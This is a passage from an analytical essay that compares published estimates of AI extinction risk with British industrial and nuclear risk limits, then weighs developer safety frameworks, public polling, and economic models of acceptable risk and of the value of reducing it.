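One practical problem with giving large accidents extra weight is that it rewards operators for dividing a hazard into pieces, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". With α = 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 10,000 units of harm, while ten separate accidents that kill 10 people each count as 1,000 units in total, although just as many people die. DNV GL gives the example of a large passenger ship that has to meet the same line as a small one. Its owner might replace it with several small ships, which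 could increase the total risk to passengers. Weighting by size also makes the total depend most on the largest accidents, which are the hardest to estimate.

DNV GL found that other industries were also moving away from F-N criteria. Many of the published lines were not in use, or were used only to suggest where a safety measure might be worth its cost. Their slopes, heights and ranges followed no consistent pattern. When the Dutch authorities applied their industrial line to the risk that Schiphol airport poses to its neighbours, the risk far exceeded it. DNV GL concluded that the line was wrong for airports and that exceeding it didn't make Schiphol unacceptable.

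HSE's guidance also converted its line into a limit on expected deaths. It gives the upper boundary as 75,000, evidently in deaths per million years, because the area under 0.01 / N between 1 and 1,000 deaths is 0.075 a year. This limit is a better basis for comparison than the extended lines because it requires no assumption about the slope beyond 1,000 deaths. Hubinger's 84 million expected deaths a year are 1.1 billion times the limit, the researchers' 4.1 million are 55 million times, and the superforecasters' 390,000 are 5 million times. Even the sceptic's 80 are about 1,100 times the limit. However, all these ratios compare a risk to the whole world with the limit for one chemical site.

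## Whether limits written for industrial sites can judge AI risk

A limit for one chemical site may be the wrong standard for a danger to everyone on Earth. HSE wrote its 50-death criterion for "a single major industrial activity", which it defined quite narrowly. Examples are all the chemical units that a company controls within one site boundary, or a single railway line that carries dangerous goods. Each activity gets its own allowance of risk, so a country with many of them already tolerates a much larger total, which may be a fairer comparison for AI.

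### A limit for all the world's plants

The UK had about 1,400 major chemical sites when O'Donnell wrote in 2009. The world has about 120 times as many people as the UK, so it would have roughly 170,000 hazardous sites if they were in the same proportion to population. The British line with a slope of −1 allows each site a frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year at 8 billion deaths. Multiplying by 170,000 gives a combined limit for all sites of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in 4.7 million years.

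| Case | Annual rate | Compared with the rescaled limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 1.05 in 100 | 50,000 times |
| Median AI researcher | 5.1 in 10,000 | 2,400 times |
| Median superforecaster | 4.9 in 100,000 | 230 times |
| Sceptic | 1 in 100 million | one-twentieth |

The sceptic's estimate now passes, although it exceeded the limit for a single site by a factor of 8,000. The other three estimates still fail by a wide margin. Hubinger's estimate would pass only if AI were allowed as much risk as 8.4 billion chemical sites combined, slightly more than one site for every person alive.

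This rescaling is generous to AI because it gives AI the entire allowance of the world's chemical plants. It also assumes that every plant uses its full allowance, although most British sites were below the criterion, many of them presumably well below it. Someone could argue for a larger allowance, since societies also tolerate dams, aircraft and other hazards, but it would have to grow another 230-fold before the superforecasters' median fell within it.

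The result still depends on the slope. With the steeper Dutch line, even 170,000 sites would have a combined limit of only 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ a year, and the sceptic's estimate would be almost four billion times that. Multiplying the 50-death criterion by the number of sites, with no slope, makes the limit too loose instead of too strict. It would allow 34 accidents a year that kill 50 or more people and, since extinction is one such accident, 34 extinctions a year.

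A slope of −1 avoids both extremes because its limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year per site can be added across sites, giving 1,700 for 170,000 sites. The rescaled test therefore compares the expected deaths from AI with the number the rules would allow from all the world's chemical plants. This is a reasonable comparison for a global hazard, and it doesn't depend on a chart drawn for Canvey Island having any special relevance to human extinction.

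### Sharing a limit among developers

A single limit covering all AI would have to be divided among developers. With equal shares, ten developers would each be allowed a 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ chance of causing extinction per year. If each released five models a year, every model's chance of causing extinction would have to be below 1 in 240 million. The 1 in 10,000 chance that Miller was willing to accept for each new GPT model would use up about 470 years of the worldwide allowance.

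Britain gives every chemical site the full limit instead of dividing it in this way. This works tolerably well because a person who lives beside one plant is usually out of reach of the next. AI developers, however, all endanger the same 8 billion people. If ten of them each only just met the British individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, everyone would face a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most that HSE would tolerate even for workers in dangerous jobs.

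British nuclear regulators faced a similar problem. In 1988 they suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 they had decided that nobody could say how many reactors this allowed, because the risks of future designs were unknown and companies would propose new stations one at a time. They went back to setting a limit for each plant. An AI regulator setting a total limit would know even less about the risks of future systems.

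Equal shares might also be wrong, because most of the danger could come from the one or two developers with the most advanced systems. If a rival would build the same system a few months later, a developer can argue that its contribution is close to zero. Every developer in the race can make this argument at once, but the total risk stays the same.

Developers already reason in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing use of "marginal risk", the difference between a new model's risk and a baseline. The baseline may be the company's previous model or a competitor's, so it can rise with every release. If each model were 10% riskier than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but after 25 steps the risk would be nearly 11 times as high. European transport regulators also use a relative standard,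 requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, which is sensible when the existing system is safe enough.

### Modelled failure rates and personal judgement

Even if a limit is scaled fairly, applying it requires a risk estimate. Engineers usually produce theirs by combining estimates for the parts of a system. Suppose a reactor's main cooling-water pumps fail once in 100 years, and its shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the reactor will lose its pumps and fail to shut down about once in 10 million years. If that is too often, the designers can add another safety system and recalculate.

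Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from AI with the usual arithmetic of nuclear risk assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that an assessor can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a modern AI model has no such parts, and its developers keep changing it. The model may also fail in ways nobody listed, such as by meeting its objective in an unforeseen way. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

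In their method, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm and write down their assumptions before choosing a broad band for each risk. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but much of it is still judgement.

The four worked cases are less structured than that, since all of them rest on personal opinions. Even a careful survey can produce estimates that are hard to reconcile. The experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new precautions. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but it isn't clear that the experts would have given a figure near 85% if asked directly.

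Defenders of the comparison can reply that nuclear and chemical assessments depend on judgement too. Records of equipment failures have gaps, which engineers fill with estimates. Human behaviour is even harder to model. At Three Mile Island the operators misread what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling, and at Chernobyl the staff disabled several safety systems to run a test. British nuclear regulators thought that human factors could raise the calculated chance of a large release by up to a factor of ten, and warned against taking a figure like one in a million literally. In the early 1990s they also held that nobody could justify claiming a failure rate below about one in 10,000 demands for safety software, because testing every combination of inputs was impossible.

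The chemical figures are also approximate. According to O'Donnell, assessments for planning decisions generally use a "cautious best estimate", with data typical of the industry instead of the particular site's record.

This reply is partly right, but AI estimates depend on judgement far more than nuclear ones do. At a nuclear plant, engineers use judgement where they lack measurements, and the regulators thought the largest of these gaps was worth a factor of ten. For AI, the whole figure comes from judgement, and the four cases differ by a factor of a million. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, which may not show whether the risk is above or below a limit.

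Even a wide range of estimates can show that a risk exceeds the limit, if the limit is low enough. Someone who is nearly sure that the sceptic is right, but gives the superforecasters' median a 0.5% chance of being right instead, would get a weighted average of 2.5 in 10 million a year. That is above the rescaled limit of 2.1 in 10 million. To get below the limit, this person would have to be about 99.6% sure of the sceptic's figure, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that.

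But the same reasoning would condemn any new technology that a few well-informed people seriously feared, whether or not they were right. A technology can fail a limit this strict partly because so little is known about it. The individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is a better test in this respect, because it is close to the risk of dying on the roads, and people have some experience of judging risks of that size. Someone torn between the sceptic's estimate and the researchers' median would have to give the researchers about a 20% chance of being right for the risk to reach that limit. If the choice were between the sceptic and Hubinger, a 1% chance that Hubinger was right would be enough.

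### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The weakness of the estimates has shaped how AI companies set their own limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguished two kinds of limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold, the kind regulators use in other industries, states what likelihood and severity of harm would be too much. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly and contagious pathogen, and requires extra safeguards once an AI system has it.

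Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds. A company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. It can also compare different dangers on one scale, and replace a safeguard when a better one comes along. But risk estimates are very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low ones.

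They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through laboratory work would create a 1 in 2,000 chance, so that ability becomes the capability threshold. If safeguards would stop nine in ten attempts, the chance falls to 1 in 20,000, and the company can release such a model with them in place. Its staff then mostly test for the ability and check the safeguards, which they can do more reliably than they can estimate the risk each time.

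Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. On that view, none of the four worked cases is enough on its own to decide whether AI development may continue.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reached much the same conclusion. It pointed out that aviation limits draw on empirical data and well-understood failures, and called capability thresholds an effective compromise. The forum's members have an interest in avoiding a limit their products might fail, but researchers without that interest share their doubts about the estimates.

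### What developers have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents that 12 developers had published. None of the developers expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

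Some AI companies have chosen a value of N, the number of deaths, but no value of F, the yearly frequency. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The British limit for a single industrial site would set F at 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths.

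The documents were vaguest about the danger most closely tied to extinction. xAI did not state how much risk of losing control over AI it would tolerate. Google DeepMind set thresholds for misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), but it called the thresholds exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them.

Stelling and colleagues scored the documents out of 100%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores are harsh partly because the criteria come from a risk management method that one of the reviewers helped write, and few companies had set out to follow it. They also measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The absence of probabilities is a simpler finding that doesn't depend on the scoring.

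In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk limits. They object that a capability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, and these can change while the model stays the same.

The laws that Stelling and colleagues describe rely on the companies' own documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a company that never stated a probability can't be fined for exceeding it. Koessler and colleagues quote a passage of the European Union's AI Act that requires the remaining risk from "high-risk" systems to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

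Raman and colleagues prefer to set "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with wide safety margins to allow for bad estimates. But for extinction risk, even a tenfold margin, which is large by engineering standards, covers only one of the six powers of ten between Hubinger's estimate and the sceptic's.

### A test that needs no exact probability

Another British test may suit AI better than an extended F-N line. HSE treats an activity as unacceptable when its risk is so high, and so inherently difficult to control, that no reasonable safeguard would inspire confidence in practice. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, on such grounds in 1967. Such bans are rare because engineers can usually find a way to control a hazard.

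To apply this test, a regulator would still need to believe the risk is high, but it wouldn't have to choose between 5% and 0.38%. It would mainly ask whether developers can show that their safeguards work. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks typically described open research directions instead of finished safeguards. A regulator who took the danger seriously could refuse permission for a superintelligence on that basis alone. The test still depends partly on the disputed probabilities, because a regulator who thought the danger imaginary would see nothing to control.

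HSE observes that a ban is an incomplete solution once a hazard is widespread, as with asbestos, which people still have to remove from old buildings. A ban on a dangerous AI model would also be incomplete if it came after people had downloaded copies.

### Who should set the limit

Some critics think AI companies shouldn't choose these limits at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse companies and AI safety organisations of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and stripping them of their meaning. In their view, this makes weak checks look like established ones and lets technologists decide how much danger everyone else must live with.

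They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, the same as the later British limit for the public. But he thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West would probably have mixed feelings about judging AI by the limits for chemical plants. They want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet established thresholds, with no special allowance for being new. However, they consider existential risk speculative, and argue that people invoke it, along with an arms race with China, to justify adopting AI faster and with weaker checks. That isn't true of everyone who worries about extinction, since some, like Miller, want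 AI development paused. Applying an industrial limit also wouldn't justify weaker checks, since three of the four estimates exceed it even after a generous rescaling. Khlaaf and Myers West's doubt about the estimates is harder to answer.

There is more agreement about who should decide than the tone of the dispute suggests. Koessler and colleagues also called regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and suggested that companies experiment with their own in the meantime. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers, governments and other rule-makers the most responsibility for dealing with them. A company that sets its own limit is therefore largely deciding how much risk other people face.

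### What the public would accept

If society is to choose the limit, it would help to know what risk people will accept, but polls in 2026 mostly measured how worried they are. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

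Worry on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that people find the risk intolerable. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many of the 27% may accept the risk, but they may equally feel unable to do anything about it, or have said "likely" without thinking hard about what it meant.

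CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This sounds a little like tolerating a risk in HSE's sense, but it doesn't show how much risk they would tolerate. Economists have tried to calculate a figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, but the answer depends on what the planner values, and the public may value other things.

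Asking people directly what risk they would accept from AI would be hard, because their answers could depend heavily on the wording. College graduates' estimates of extinction risk varied enormously with how the Forecasting Research Institute worded its question, and answers about the highest acceptable risk could be just as sensitive. It might work better to name a familiar danger, such as the yearly risk of dying on the roads, and ask whether the acceptable risk from AI should be higher or lower.

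## Counting benefits: life expectancy and willingness to pay

Every comparison so far has counted AI's possible harms but not its possible benefits. HSE's scheme does weigh benefits, but only for risks below the upper limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks leaving out the benefits distorts the whole question, because advanced AI might save the people it endangers from dying of other causes. Economists have asked how much risk faster growth could justify, and how much society should pay to make AI safer.

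### From deaths to life-years

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. On this view, extinction would bring 8 billion deaths forward by about 40 years on average, rather than add deaths that would never otherwise have happened.

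Bostrom therefore counts years of life instead of deaths. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average.

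Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Never launching it gives the average person 40 more years, and launching it now gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − x. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off would fall to 33%.

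Hubinger's 10% shows how much the change of unit matters. It equals 800 million expected deaths. In life-years, the expected loss is 10% × 8 billion people × 40 years, or 32 billion years. The expected gain is 90% × 8 billion people × 1,360 years, or 9.8 trillion years, about 300 times as much.

Many readers will find 1,400 years hard to take seriously, but the argument doesn't need anything like that. To offset a risk x, success has to add 40 × x / (1 − x) years to the average life. If each worked case is treated as the risk of a single launch today, the results are:

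| Case | Chance of extinction | Extra life needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 10% | 4.4 years |
| Median AI researcher | 5% | 2.1 years |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 56 days |
| Sceptic | 1 in 10 million | 2 minutes |

An AI that cured a few major diseases might add four years to the average life. Measured by life expectancy, even a risk 105 times the British limit could be worth taking.

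Bostrom has said, in reply to a critic online, that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, under the given assumptions, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The misreading is understandable, because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the 97% in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The paper also says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

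### Waiting for a safer launch

The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows a delay. For each year of waiting, the average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, but researchers get another year to make the launch safer.

The model assumes that safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion, g, every year. Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

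launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is −ln(1 − g), the continuous version of g. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the cut-off is 19%. If it halves the risk every year, the cut-off is 3.4%. The option of waiting therefore lowers the cut-off well below 97%, and faster progress lowers it further.

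With Hubinger's estimate of 10%, someone following this model would launch immediately if safety improved by 10% a year, but wait about 19 months if it improved by 50% a year.

Discounting, or giving less weight to years further in the future, also lowers the cut-off. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years people can expect now are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years are worth only 33. The cut-off for launching now instead of never drops from 97% to 44%. If success brings 20 extra years, the cut-off drops from 33% to 15%, which is still above Hubinger's estimate.

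Bostrom's tables of the best delay show how these factors interact:

| Risk if launched today | Yearly cut in risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

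The fifth row is alarming because, without discounting, the model favours gambling everyone's life on a coin toss. Safety improves so slowly in this case that most people would die of other causes while they waited. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. A later version of the model therefore values each extra year less the longer a life already is, which lengthens most of the delays, usually only slightly. The delays shorten again if life after a successful launch is assumed to be better as well as longer.

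The most detailed versions split the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and the time after. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could drive the work underground, shift it to the military or become a permanent ban.

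### What it is worth to remove the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make it safer.

The calculation starts from the "value of a statistical life", which American government agencies set at about $10 million. It measures what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. HSE's £1.65 million is the same kind of figure, though far lower.

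Multiplying this value by a person's risk gives the amount that removing the risk is worth to them. For a 1% risk, that is 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000). The individual risks calculated earlier convert in the same way:

| Case | Individual risk per year | Value of removing it, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
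| Hubinger | 1.05 in 100 | $105,000 |
| Median AI researcher | 5.1 in 10,000 | $5,100 |
| Median superforecaster | 4.9 in 100,000 | $490 |
| Sceptic | 1 in 100 million | 10 cents |

A risk exactly at the British public limit would be worth $1,000 a year to remove.

These figures are American, and people in poorer countries could not pay nearly as much. Even Americans could not pay $105,000 each, because they don't produce that much. The $10 million figure is also meant for small risks. As people give up more of their income, each further dollar becomes harder to spare, so multiplying $10 million by a large risk overstates what they would pay to remove it.

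Jones's full model allows for this. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove only half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

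All these inputs are uncertain, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied most of them, with starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

The worked cases also give mixed results. The researchers' annual rate comes to about 0.5% over ten years, which would justify spending roughly 8% of GDP. Hubinger's 10% would justify spending more than the 23% of GDP that Jones found for a 2% risk. The superforecasters' rate comes to only 0.05% over ten years, which would justify no spending, since the best amount in Jones's model is already zero at 0.1%.

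That zero shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on the assumption that even the first dollars spent add very little safety. If some precautions are cheap and effective, like the gas safety checks that HSE enforced, they could be worth paying for at much lower levels of risk.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, examines whether to build advanced AI at all. An imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity must choose between two options. Without advanced AI, people's consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk. With it, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies as soon as AI takes over.

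The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, θ (theta), which also measures aversion to risk. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept is:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
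| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 |

When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so decades of rapid growth are worth a large risk of extinction. When θ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit. Growth can only bring people closer to that limit, while extinction would take away all the well-being they already have.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how close people already are to the model's ceiling on the value of life. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, where subsistence is the level at which the model gives life no value. When θ is 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the value of the best possible life, so no amount of growth could justify much risk. If consumption is instead 100 times subsistence, the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 6%.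 The 0.28% figure is therefore much less reliable than it looks, even for a reader who accepts a θ of 1.5.

If we again treat each worked case as a single gamble, only the sceptic's estimate passes at a threshold of 0.28%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% narrowly fails. At a threshold of 6%, the superforecasters' and researchers' estimates also pass, and at 45% all four do.

In the main case, the planner would also accept certain extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over. This is because, at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date counts for only about 0.28% of the total.

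A planner can accept a risk of extinction and still want it reduced. When θ is 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than go without AI. Yet that planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, whichever value of θ is right. Their planner is in much the same position as people who live with a "tolerable" risk in HSE's sense.

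Growiec and Prettner count higher consumption as a benefit but not longer lives, which are central to Bostrom's case. They say that including medical cures would favour the gamble. Jones reports finding in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

### Objections the models can absorb

A common objection is that comparing building AI with never building it leaves out slower, safer routes. This objection is strong against the 97% figure but much weaker against Bostrom's later models, in which the acceptable risk falls as safety work speeds up.

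A slower route might also include medicine developed without superintelligence. If ordinary research could give everyone 1,400 years, a launch would add nothing to life expectancy, and any risk of extinction would be too high unless the launch brought some other benefit. Bostrom similarly accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, because most people now alive would survive the wait.

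Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. But treatments designed by a superintelligence might need trials too. In the basic model, everyone has the low death rate from the moment of launch, which overstates the benefit of launching early.

Others object that the model assumes the medical benefits, but we can give them a probability instead. Suppose that a launch without a catastrophe has a chance b of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. To offset Hubinger's 10% risk, b has to be only about 1 in 300. That low threshold may reassure people who like the argument, but it also shows how easily a slim chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else. With 3% discounting, the required b rises to about 14%.

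The average also hides differences between people. Suppose again that success adds 20 years to every life. A person with five years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 80%, but a person with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. The old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch.

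Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life. That view would favour the young and a later launch. He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Objections to the method itself

Other critics raise objections that better inputs would not resolve. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people want. He suspects that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Such a person might care about their children, or about humanity continuing after them, and Bostrom's paper deliberately sets future generations aside.

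Bostrom thinks people's feelings for living relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. No opposing preference offsets a wish for humanity to survive. A modeller could count that wish as a further loss from extinction, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

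According to a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The model therefore gives the same score to a 10% chance of killing everyone and to the certain death of 800 million people, chosen by lottery, so that the other 7.2 billion can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the lottery mass murder, however many life-years it produced. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even when the consequences are the same. That may well be right, but the model counts only life-years, so it can't capture this difference.

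Consent raises a similar difficulty. In ordinary surgery, the patient decides whether to take the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first.

Häggström admits that medical rules for consent don't transfer easily to a whole planet. If every person had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affected many people. Häggström would settle for democratic consent, with elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suggests the support of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

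At present, a few company heads and political leaders are likely to make the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks, in which case the θ behind the real decision would be lower than most people's. They add that individuals may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept the same risk of extinction, because a family or a society can outlive any one of its members.

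Even people who think carefully about extinction risk can choose a limit that would be dangerous if companies applied it repeatedly. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would let AI development continue if the total chance of extinction were below 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. If companies instead accepted a 2% chance with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

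British regulators would normally refuse to weigh benefits against a risk in the unacceptable region. The fairness argument behind their fixed limit, which HSE illustrated with a dam, is weaker for AI because the 8 billion people at risk are also the people who might live longer. But it still applies, because a healthy 20-year-old who would prefer an ordinary lifespan to the gamble can't opt out, and nothing in these models guarantees that the cures would reach everyone who had shared the risk.

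## What a count of deaths leaves out

Bostrom's model deliberately leaves out future generations. Expected deaths, individual risk and F-N curves also leave them out, because they count only the people a hazard kills. Many philosophers think such a count greatly understates how bad extinction would be. Some of their reasons are facts about extinction that hold on any ethical view, while others depend on disputed ideas about the value of people who don't exist yet.

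### Separate deaths and shared deaths

Imagine two hazards. One is a disease that doesn't spread, which gives each of the world's 8 billion people a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every year. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of killing everyone at once.

| | Disease | Shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 800,000 | 800,000 |
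| Deaths in a typical year | 797,000 to 803,000 | 0 |
| F-N curve | 800,000 events a year at N = 1, none above | flat at 1 in 10,000 up to 8 billion |
| Chance that humanity survives it for 10,000 years | practically certain | 37% |

Both hazards are exactly at the British limit for individual risk, and only the F-N curve distinguishes them. The disease would add about 1.3% to the 63 million deaths that already occur each year, but humanity would survive. The shared hazard would more likely than not end humanity within 10,000 years.

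That difference is indisputable, but it doesn't imply that shared deaths are worse. Economists call the view that shared deaths are worse "catastrophe aversion". *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it as preferring, of two hazards with the same expected deaths, the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Anyone who minds each extra death more than the one before would have this preference.

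*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows how the spread of possible death tolls depends on the links between people's risks. Suppose one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance. If the risks are independent, the probability that both die is 1 in 8. That probability can rise to 1 in 4 if the same events tend to kill both, or fall to zero if different events kill each of them. Expected deaths are 0.75 in all three cases. An extinction hazard links everyone's risk completely, so it is as catastrophic as those individual risks allow. Bernard and colleagues add that it isn't obvious society should be averse to catastrophes.

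Two air travel examples discussed by Rheinberger and Treich show what a count of deaths leaves out. The American president and vice president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. He thought they should fly together, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others. Extinction resembles both cases because it would leave nobody to grieve and nobody to take over.

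Fairness doesn't clearly count against shared deaths either. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk equally. For example, suppose a group of 100 people could either sacrifice one member or have everyone take an independent 1 in 100 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Taking equal chances is fairer, but it creates a 26% chance that two or more people die, so someone who only wanted to avoid large death tolls would choose the sacrifice. With extinction this conflict disappears, because everyone already has the same risk and nobody can pass their share to anyone else.

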